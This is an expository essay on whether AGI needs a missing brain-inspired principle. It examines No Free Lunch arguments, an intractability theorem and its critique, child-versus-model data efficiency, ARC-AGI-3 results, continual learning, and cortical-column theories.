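Deutsch's case against training is philosophical, but others appeal to mathematics. Some neuroscientists use the No Free Lunch theorem, from the 1990s, to argue that AGI has to borrow the brain's assumptions about the world. A theorem from 2024 is meant to prove the stronger claim that nobody can create human-level intelligence by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

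### No free lunch

Suppose a learner must find a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each pair of binary digits. It has seen that 00 gives 0 and 01 gives 1, and must predict the results for 10 and 11. Four rules fit what it has seen. One learner predicts that the result will still match the second digit, another predicts that it will now be the opposite of the second digit, and a third always predicts 1. The table shows how many of the two predictions each learner would get right.

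| True results for 10 and 11 | Copier (predicts 0, 1) | Contrarian (predicts 1, 0) | Lazy learner (predicts 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each unseen pair gives 1 under half of the remaining rules and 0 under the other half, so every way of guessing averages one right out of two. The same holds for longer strings of digits. Let *F* be the set of all binary functions that agree with the training data, and let err(*A*, *f*) be the fraction of unseen inputs that learner *A* gets wrong when the true function is *f*. Then

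(1/|*F*|) Σ err(*A*, *f*) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over every *f* in *F*. The answer is the same whatever *A* is.

David Wolpert published a general version of this result for learning in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready published a counterpart for optimisation, the search for an input for which a function has a high value. They proved that any two search methods that never try the same input twice do equally well after the same number of tries, averaged over all possible functions. People cite both results as "the" No Free Lunch theorem, although the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists them separately.

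### From the theorem to the brain

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) cite the 1997 theorem in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* to argue that AGI needs the principles behind the brain's data efficiency. They reason that no algorithm can learn efficiently in every domain, so an efficient learner must make assumptions. The more it assumes, the faster it learns and the fewer problems it can handle. AGI therefore needs assumptions specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to cover what people do well. Since the brain shows that such assumptions exist, they conclude that researchers should look for them there.

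The theorem supports the start of this argument, that a learner needs some inductive bias. It gives much less support to the rest, because it counts all functions equally and most functions are nothing like the problems people face. For example, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 binary digits, and so 2 to the power 1,048,576 functions that assign each input a 0 or a 1. Fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,000 programs are shorter than a million bits, so these programs can compute fewer than one in 10 to the power 14,000 of the functions. Practically all the others are random tables that nobody could learn except by memorising them. The problems people solve come from a world with stable laws and objects that persist, so a learner can do badly on random tables and still solve those problems.

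George and his colleagues accept this. They write that "the world is not random" and that the brain's circuits exploit the world's regularities. But the theorem applies to brains too, so a person's predictions, averaged over all possible functions, are no better than chance. We know that brains have good biases because we see how quickly people learn, and the theorem doesn't strengthen that evidence.

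To find a suitable bias, George and his colleagues recommend looking for features of the brain that match some regularity in the world and also make computation easier, a method they used to design a vision model. But if a bias works because it matches the world, someone could find it by studying the world. The convolutional networks that transformed image recognition apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Research on the visual cortex partly inspired their design, but anyone could notice from photographs that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

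Training can also supply biases. A model trained on a wide range of text applies what it learned there to new tasks, as GPT-2 did with its list of house prices. These learned biases would not help if the new task were a random table, but new tasks are rarely random.

George and his colleagues say that AGI *needs* the brain's principles, but they also make the milder claim that looking into the brain "helps to speed up our search" for the right biases. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the quickest way to AGI. The No Free Lunch theorem can't establish it, because the theorem doesn't cover how long it takes to find a bias, either in a brain or by experiment.

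### Learning to behave like a person

The 2024 theorem is about one task, producing a program that behaves like a person. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without errors or gaps, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent.

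Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and each behaviour is a shorter or longer string from a finite set *B*. In a given situation, people might do any of the things in a smaller set *B*ₛ. The pairs of situations and behaviours follow a probability distribution *D*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

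The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The extra term ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human in each situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* at 100 and ε at 1/*n*², a program that succeeded 1.01% of the time would pass. Ingenia's method needs to find such a program only with probability δ(*n*), which may shrink under the same limit.

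Van Rooij and her colleagues prove that this modest task is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million of them. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second 40 million years.

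More precisely, they show that Ingenia's task is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, as with a large sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method solves *every* instance of an NP-hard problem, though many instances may still be easy.

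### How the proof works

The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs, each made of a string of *n* digits and one extra digit. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold, and the solver must decide which. Either a fast program of at most *k* bits always predicts the extra digit from the string, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip.

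Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these possibilities apart is intractable, even though they are very different. Encryption gives an idea of why. If the string and a secret key together determine the extra digit, a short program containing the key predicts the digit perfectly, but the digits look random to anyone without the key.

Van Rooij and her colleagues then argue by contradiction:

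1. Suppose that some fast method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the pairs from the puzzle. Treat each string as a situation and the extra digit as what a person did, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh pairs.
4. Repeat many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

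The repetition is necessary because M may fail on most attempts. If it succeeded only 1% of the time, 500 attempts would reduce the risk of missing a good program to less than 1%. If M is fast, the whole procedure is fast, and it would solve a puzzle that no fast method can solve. Therefore, no fast M exists.

From this, van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will respond wrongly in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building these abilities separately and joining them, because that would amount to a fast way of building the whole. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation and that a program for it exists, but deny that anyone can find one in practice. They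 are particularly critical of companies that call AGI inevitable.

### Whose behaviour?

The weak point is the step where the proof gives M the puzzle's pairs and treats them as human behaviour. A method that learned quickly from people might fail on strings that depend on a secret key, and then there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof works only if M must succeed on *every* distribution that a fast program can generate. The theorem's appendix does require this, but that makes it a theorem about learning arbitrary functions, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

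Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct label", every step of the proof stays the same, and it seems to show that no machine can learn to label these photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same substitution works for deciding whether a picture is lighter or darker than mid-grey, which is easy for pictures of any size. This second example answers the possible objection that the theorem concerns what happens as problems grow, while ImageNet's photographs have a fixed size.

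Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone predicting chess moves can ignore every move that breaks the rules, and someone predicting speech can ignore most strings of letters. Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy answers that these still include vast numbers of distributions that no human would produce.

The theorem's own assumptions strengthen the objection. Van Rooij and her colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. If that program is short enough, a method that ignored the data and printed the program would solve the human case immediately. Nobody knows how to write that method today, but its existence means that the human case cannot be NP-hard by itself, unless every problem in NP is easy. Only a large family of cases can be NP-hard, and the theorem does not show that human behaviour is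 one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in the same journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have since restated their conclusion as established, without addressing this objection.

### Could someone repair the proof?

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. An alternative is to find a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as an encrypted message. People can follow almost any set of instructions, so perhaps their behaviour includes the output of every algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and the intermediate steps they write down might make the algorithm easier to learn. If the data left those steps out, the task could be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, AGI doesn't require predicting messages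 that a person encrypts with a secret random key, which nobody can learn to do.

A proof about actual machines would also have to show that no inductive bias of a real learner makes human behaviour easy to learn, though Guerzhoy does not count this as an error in the existing proof. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij stated the result with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The published theorem does cover some restricted classes, including ordinary feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. But two learners that choose from the same class can still tend to find different networks. That tendency is also a bias, and it could make human behaviour easier to learn without helping with the puzzle.

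Even a repaired proof might not establish much about a machine of a particular size. Van Rooij and her colleagues say that their task might be manageable for small *n* and astronomical for situations of human complexity, but their theorem doesn't specify where one turns into the other. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. That is too sweeping, since modern encryption depends on problems that are infeasible to solve at practical sizes.

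They also claim that today's AI fails even their low standard of doing slightly better than chance, but for language this looks false. Suppose an LLM has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and 100 of them would be acceptable at some point in a text. Choosing at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. A current LLM picks an acceptable token almost every time, even after 100,000 tokens of earlier text, which amounts to more than a million binary digits of "situation". Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that text from the internet leaves out most of the writer's circumstances, but they apply their conclusion to language as a separate ability.

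Their warning about superficial tests is better supported. Some models have scored perfectly on new examples from the distribution they were trained on but dropped to chance on examples from a different one. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) discusses such failures and argues that general intelligence needs exact learning, which requires a system to be right on every input instead of most. This standard is much higher than Ingenia's. It gives researchers a reason to change how they train and test models, but failures by particular networks don't prove that no learner could meet it.

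### Evolution, children and neuroscientists

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how humans came to exist. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that the Earth is a physical system that produced organisms with language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either the standard conjecture about NP is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. An observer can't rule out such luck, as Shulman and Bostrom's work on evolution showed, but it is a lot to assume for the sake of an argument against machine learning.

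Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that evolution produced human behaviour by keeping whatever survived, without having to match a given pattern of behaviour. That may have been a much easier problem than Ingenia's. But AGI developers don't have to match human behaviour either. Their machine may prove theorems or diagnose illnesses in a way no person would. If the theorem doesn't apply to evolution because evolution had no behaviour to match, it may not apply to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers either.

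Children are a harder case for the theorem, because they learn to behave like the people around them, and do so far better than chance after a few years. Ingenia may use any method, including one with the useful assumptions in a child's genome built in, so those assumptions don't exempt children from the theorem. If the theorem means that no feasible method can learn human behaviour from examples, children refute it. If it means only that each method fails on some distribution, children are no exception, since they can't crack codes by looking at examples, and the theorem is no more of an obstacle to AI than to them. A comment on the forum post *Complexity no bar to AI* similarly argues that if intelligence required fast solutions to the hardest problems in NP, people would be "as dumb as rocks".

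If the theorem rules out ordinary machine learning, discovering the brain's learning algorithm wouldn't get around it, because Ingenia could use that algorithm too. Knowledge of the brain's wiring would be different, since samples of behaviour don't contain it. But some of the same researchers have argued that explaining minds is also intractable. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes their earlier theorems about another imaginary scientist, Dr Conjectura, whose intractable problem is to infer the process behind a system's behaviour from data on that behaviour and background assumptions about how the system might work. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) suggests that similar barriers may limit attempts to match measurements of the brain to behaviour.

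These results have the same limitation as the theorem about AI. Neuroscientists only have to explain the brains that exist, which may be easy or hard cases, not every conceivable brain. Newton likewise didn't need a method that could find the law behind every conceivable set of observations. Anyone who takes worst-case results as a practical barrier to training should also take them as a barrier to neuroscience, and would then have no reason to expect the missing principle from either.

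Most of the remaining arguments against training are about how much data it would need. Guerzhoy sorted well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit each implies, and found that many amount to the claim that a network could represent what it needs but will not learn it from a feasible amount of data. He reads LeCun's argument this way, since a large enough network could in principle contain a model of the world. Nobody has proved such a claim for human abilities. For now, the only way to test it is to measure how much a given learner achieves with a given amount of experience.

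## What can people do that AI systems cannot, and does the gap show a missing principle?

People learn from far less experience than AI systems do, and keep learning all their lives. Many other gaps between people and machines have narrowed so fast that any list of them needs dates. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that in late October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 59 points. A combined score doesn't show how unevenly models improve. On a set of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high in September as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July. Yet TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra only equalled its predecessor on the version of the index then in use, and did worse on some tests, including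 reasoning over long texts.

### How many words does a child need?

Recordings of families suggest that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words. That is 300,000 to a million times as many words as a child hears by twelve. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that hopes to close this gap, claims in The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models.

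Driving gives a similar figure. A writer for Transformer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability. Qwen3 also learned more than a hundred languages and a good deal of programming, law and medicine, which no twelve-year-old has done. The new driver had already spent sixteen years watching traffic and avoiding obstacles.

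Children also take in more than words. Each eye sends the brain something like 10 million bits a second, so over twelve years of waking life the two eyes send about 550 terabytes. That is more data than Qwen3's training text, which takes up about 150 terabytes. But most of the visual data is redundant, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also still learn to talk, so a large gap remains, at least for language.

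### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from an amount of language realistic for a child. One track allows up to 10 million words of text and another up to 100 million (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, 2026). Entrants may go through the text ten times and use unlimited computing power (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). The organisers do not try to simulate a whole childhood, so the networks have no bodies and cannot learn by asking questions.

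Many of the tests concern grammar. The network receives two nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs near the gate are barking" and "The dogs near the gate is barking", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the other tests in this year's round. Some check whether a network can keep track of objects as they move in a story. Others check whether the same words are difficult for the network as for human readers, and whether it learns words in roughly the order children do.

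Small networks do surprisingly well on grammar. The organisers of the 2023 round reported that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Later winners have mostly refined known methods. The best entry in the 10-million-word track in 2025 learned by filling in hidden words, and its designers improved it by changing which words they hid as training went on.

Eighteen teams entered *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which scored language understanding and resemblance to human cognition separately. A system that matched its internal representations to the brain won the cognitive track, while a compact conventional network trained on a graded curriculum won for language understanding. One competition can't settle much, but in this one the system that won for resembling human cognition was not the best at understanding Chinese.

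BabyLM weakens the common argument that AI systems must be missing a principle because they need far more text than a child does. If ordinary gradient descent can learn most English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, then grammar doesn't require trillions of words, and the rest of the text must supply something else, much of it knowledge of the world. The winner of the 2024 round still scored below 60% on a test of basic physical and social facts on which guessing scores 50%. No BabyLM entry can hold a conversation as a twelve-year-old can, so the competition has narrowed the gap in data efficiency without closing it.

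### Did evolution do the pretraining?

In Azerbayev's dialogue, Edmund credited children's quick learning to evolution. On this view, the experience of all our ancestors counts as pretraining, and childhood merely adjusts the result. But apart from culture, nearly everything children inherit from those ancestors must pass through the genome. Culture reaches them through the words and sights already counted.

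The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 775 megabytes. Qwen3's training text, even compressed to one bit per character, would fill more than 20,000 genomes. A complete wiring diagram of the brain would not fit either. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of where 10¹⁴ synapses lead would need 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, almost 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

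The 775-megabyte limit is generous, because natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, and that tenth also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system. A list of every single-letter difference between human and chimpanzee DNA would take only about 40 megabytes.

So babies can't be born with a library of facts, or with connections that evolution has tuned one by one, as gradient descent tunes parameters. They could easily be born with good rules for learning. A working transformer and its training procedure fit in a few hundred lines of code, or some tens of kilobytes, and a reward function can be shorter still. *Transformer* mentions that newborns minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. A crude face template takes very little information to specify, yet it directs a baby's attention to the people who will talk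 to it.

So even if evolution gave the child this advantage, we would still need to explain how the child learns so efficiently. Evolution would have supplied a compact learning algorithm, a set of biases or a set of reward functions, the kinds of thing Marblestone suspects AI lacks. But a compact inheritance need not be a single principle. Eighty megabytes could contain one elegant rule or a hundred thousand unrelated adjustments, and Thompson's evolved chip showed that even a small design can be very hard to understand.

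### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests faster learning, within a single game. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it consists of 135 small video games made by an in-house studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects so players can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and bounce off each other. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

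The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model that needs fewer than the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score.

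When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, and the foundation's revised paper in April put it at 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with different software around the same model.

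That software, the harness, passes each new frame to the model and controls which parts of its earlier work the model can still see. The standard harness lets Astra select notes to carry forward. The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, which would make a person play badly too. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about forty frames of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced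 a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but this kind of memory isn't specific to one benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use and objected only to harnesses built for the test. The foundation's trials provide good evidence for his objection. A harness that researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% in one game but left it at zero in another. The 62.7% figure is still right for comparing Astra with earlier models under the same conditions, though the 99.9% figure better describes what Astra can do when it remembers its own reasoning.

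### How people do on the same games

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. By this it means only that at least two people solved each game, out of about ten who usually tried it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the claim. The foundation paid 458 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, without telling them that the games were a test for AI. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. Across the 25 public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

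OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's results, which come from a hidden set of games that is harder for both people and machines. But an ordinary person would be very unlikely to score close to 100% on the hidden games.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The baseline is the median among only those people who completed the level, so on this test Astra learns the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical successful person.

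The result is less impressive by other measures of efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human players earned roughly $130 for a session of about nine games, or under $15 per game before small bonuses. Astra also began with an enormous amount of training, which the score does not adjust for. A test that counts only moves therefore measures just part of the efficiency that Chollet defined in 2019.

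Some of that experience may have come from similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the foundation had published the format of ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder suggested that training on similar puzzles could explain part of its gain. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on similar puzzles can improve reasoning about them.

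The evidence of familiarity with the older tests was stronger. While solving a puzzle for the foundation, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for ARC's numbered cells, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

Researchers also disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance to perception rather than planning, because models receive each picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation had concluded that perception was not the limit, because models could solve some games from the same grids when given a strategy. If perception is the limit, a low score is weak evidence that a principle of reasoning is missing. Astra's high score is easier to interpret, because a system can't finish these games efficiently without working out their rules. But the games have fixed rules and goals,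 and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Learning that lasts

A person who learns one of these games can still know how to play it a year later. Astra's parameters don't change while it plays, so once its record of the game is gone, it has to learn the game again. Developers could keep training a model after its release, but training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

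It happens because the same parameters serve many tasks. Let *L*ₒ be the loss on an old task and *L*ₙ the loss on a new one. Let ∇*L* be the list of ∂*L*/∂*w* for every parameter *w*. A step of gradient descent on the new task changes the parameters by −η∇*L*ₙ. For a small step, the loss on the old task then changes by about

−η (∇*L*ₒ · ∇*L*ₙ).

The dot means that we multiply the two entries for each parameter and add up the results. If the two tasks mostly need the parameters to move in opposite directions, this sum is negative and the loss on the old task goes up. When training uses only new examples, the algorithm doesn't take that loss into account. In ordinary training, developers avoid the problem by shuffling all the examples together, so that the steps reflect the whole range of material. People have to learn from experiences in the order they happen, yet a child who starts French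 at school doesn't usually lose English.

Developers have some partial remedies. They can mix old examples into the new training, which takes more computation as the old material accumulates. They can also freeze the original parameters and train a small additional set for each new task. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a method that gives a model an example of the new task, then trains it to answer the same way without the example. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. That is a real advance, but a person picks up far more skills in a year at work.

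Products mostly rely on the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can read about 1,500 pages, according to PYMNTS. That is roughly 750,000 words, as many as a child hears in six weeks to five months. When the window fills, the software can summarise older material, or the model can consult notes it saved earlier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* counts carrying lessons from one level to the next as a form of continual learning, and Astra's results suggest that a good record is enough to do this.

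A record works less well for skills that people can't put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and she couldn't pass that ability to a colleague in a memo. Frequent retraining may help AI systems learn such skills. The software company Cursor said in 2025 that it was training its code-completion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. But such a model learns what suits many users on average rather than how to do a particular job in a particular office.

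Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to found Core Automation, considers continuous learning essential for AGI. Amodei, in his interview with Patel, thought that broad training and a long context might be enough for most purposes without it. They disagree partly about how much of a job people can write down, and for many jobs nobody has tried to measure that.

### Long tasks

Remembering information and avoiding mistakes both matter more as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon was a few minutes for the best model of early 2023 and at least 16 hours for a model METR tested in 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure no longer clearly shows how much the newest models have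 improved.

A model that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and completes half of all 16-hour tasks. It would then complete 80% of tasks lasting about five hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures are less regular, and people fail at long tasks too. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. A long horizon on such tasks may not carry over to running a school or managing a building site.

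### From a gap to a missing principle

Machines may lack an ability because no known method can produce it, or because nobody has applied the known methods in the right way. The three versions of ARC-AGI are an unusually clear record of gaps that closed or narrowed. The early and late results don't all come from the same hidden set of tasks, but that can't explain differences this large.

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between them |
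|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) | About 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (April 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

People have been too quick to treat such gaps as evidence that AI lacks something fundamental. In an early trial of the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best AI entry scored 12.58%, while most human players succeeded. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cited this as evidence that AI systems lacked the capacity for autonomous learning that is central to human intelligence. Within months, Astra was learning such games in fewer moves than most people. Part of the earlier gap had come from software that discarded the models' reasoning.

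ARC-AGI-1 supports the engineering claim less well. Developers made language models enormously larger between 2019 and 2024, but the models still did badly on the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the latest models did poorly on it if they had to answer without reasoning first. Scores rose when developers adapted models to each puzzle during the test, and rose further when they trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this reasoning the key innovation. So the gap did show that the models lacked something, which making them larger had not supplied.

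It is as hard to decide whether this was a discovery as it was for the transformer. Reinforcement learning was already old, and researchers had known since 2022 that LLMs solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. If it was a discovery, it supports the new-idea claim but gives little support to the brain-principle claim, because developers found it by experimenting with language models and didn't need a new result about brains.

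The gap in data efficiency has been harder to close. BabyLM's entrants have made progress on grammar, but nobody has trained a generally capable model on anything close to the number of words a child hears. One explanation is that companies had little reason to economise while text was cheap and plentiful. That makes the gap weaker evidence than it looks, because a problem that few people have worked on hard may have an ordinary solution. But even if Core Automation achieved its goal of using 100 times less data, its model would still need between 3,000 and 10,000 times as many words as a child hears. Even allowing for everything else that LLMs learn, it would be surprising if better tuning alone made up the difference. Of these gaps, this one is the best evidence that brains use methods or biases that AI lacks.

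It is much weaker evidence that AGI needs them. A child has to learn everything individually, whereas a company can train a model once and run millions of copies, so inefficient training can still be worthwhile. The inefficiency becomes an obstacle where the data doesn't exist, as with a rare disease, a new branch of science or the customs of one small firm. In those cases, a trained model has to learn from its context, and Astra's results show that this can be very efficient.

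Today's best systems therefore learn slowly when their parameters change. They can learn quickly without changing them, but they have no dependable way to turn what they learn this way into lasting skill. People do this routinely. A nurse's hundredth shift is easier than her first, even if she has written nothing down. If a principle is missing, it more likely concerns how quick learning becomes lasting skill than how to solve unfamiliar problems, although Shenfeld's experiments suggest that researchers might find it without studying brains.

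## Which features of the brain have been proposed as the missing principle?

Nobody knows in detail how brains turn quick learning into lasting skill. Researchers looking for a missing principle in the brain have proposed a single algorithm repeated throughout the cortex, built-in assumptions about the world, an ability to infer any part of experience from any other part, and innate reward functions that guide learning.

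### One algorithm for the whole cortex

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the folded sheet that covers most of a human brain. Different areas handle sight, hearing, touch, movement and language, but almost all of it has six layers of cells. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle used electrodes to study the touch area of a cat's cortex and found that neurons stacked above one another usually responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He called such a stack a column. In 1978 he proposed that all columns perform the same basic computation, and that an area specialises in sight or hearing only because of where its signals come from.

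Experiments in which an area of cortex receives unusual signals support him. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected the nerve fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes into the pathway that normally carries sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed neurons tuned to the angle of a line, much like those in visual cortex, and the animals used their auditory cortex to respond to light. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and they make more mistakes if researchers disrupt it with magnetic pulses.

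The cortex is less uniform than Mountcastle's proposal suggests. A monkey's primary visual cortex has about twice as many neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface as most other areas, and its motor cortex almost lacks the layer that receives most incoming signals in other areas. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for each eye and others have hardly any, with no obvious difference in how well they see. The cortex's six layers also don't seem necessary for intelligence. Marblestone pointed out to Patel that birds may have evolved an equivalent of the cortex that is organised differently.

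Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, we still would not know which algorithm it runs. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) starts from much the same anatomy as Mountcastle's followers and proposes a memory that stores each piece of information as a small set of active neurons and retrieves it by matching part of that set. He thinks the cerebellum runs a version of the same algorithm, although its wiring looks very different from the cortex's. His algorithm fits into 50 lines of code, which he considers strong evidence for it, but many other algorithms are just as short.

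AI already has a repeated, general-purpose module. A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers, and the same design works for text, images and sound. Mountcastle's idea would therefore identify something missing from AI only if a cortical column can do something useful that a transformer's layers can't.

### Columns that learn whole objects

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later the research company Numenta, has proposed the Thousand Brains Theory as a possible answer. It says that each column of cortex learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how the sense organ moves. A fingertip touches only a small part of a mug at a time, but as it slides along the mug, a column can record what the fingertip feels at each location. In the usual account of vision, by contrast, early areas of cortex detect edges, later areas combine them into parts, and only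 the last areas represent whole objects.

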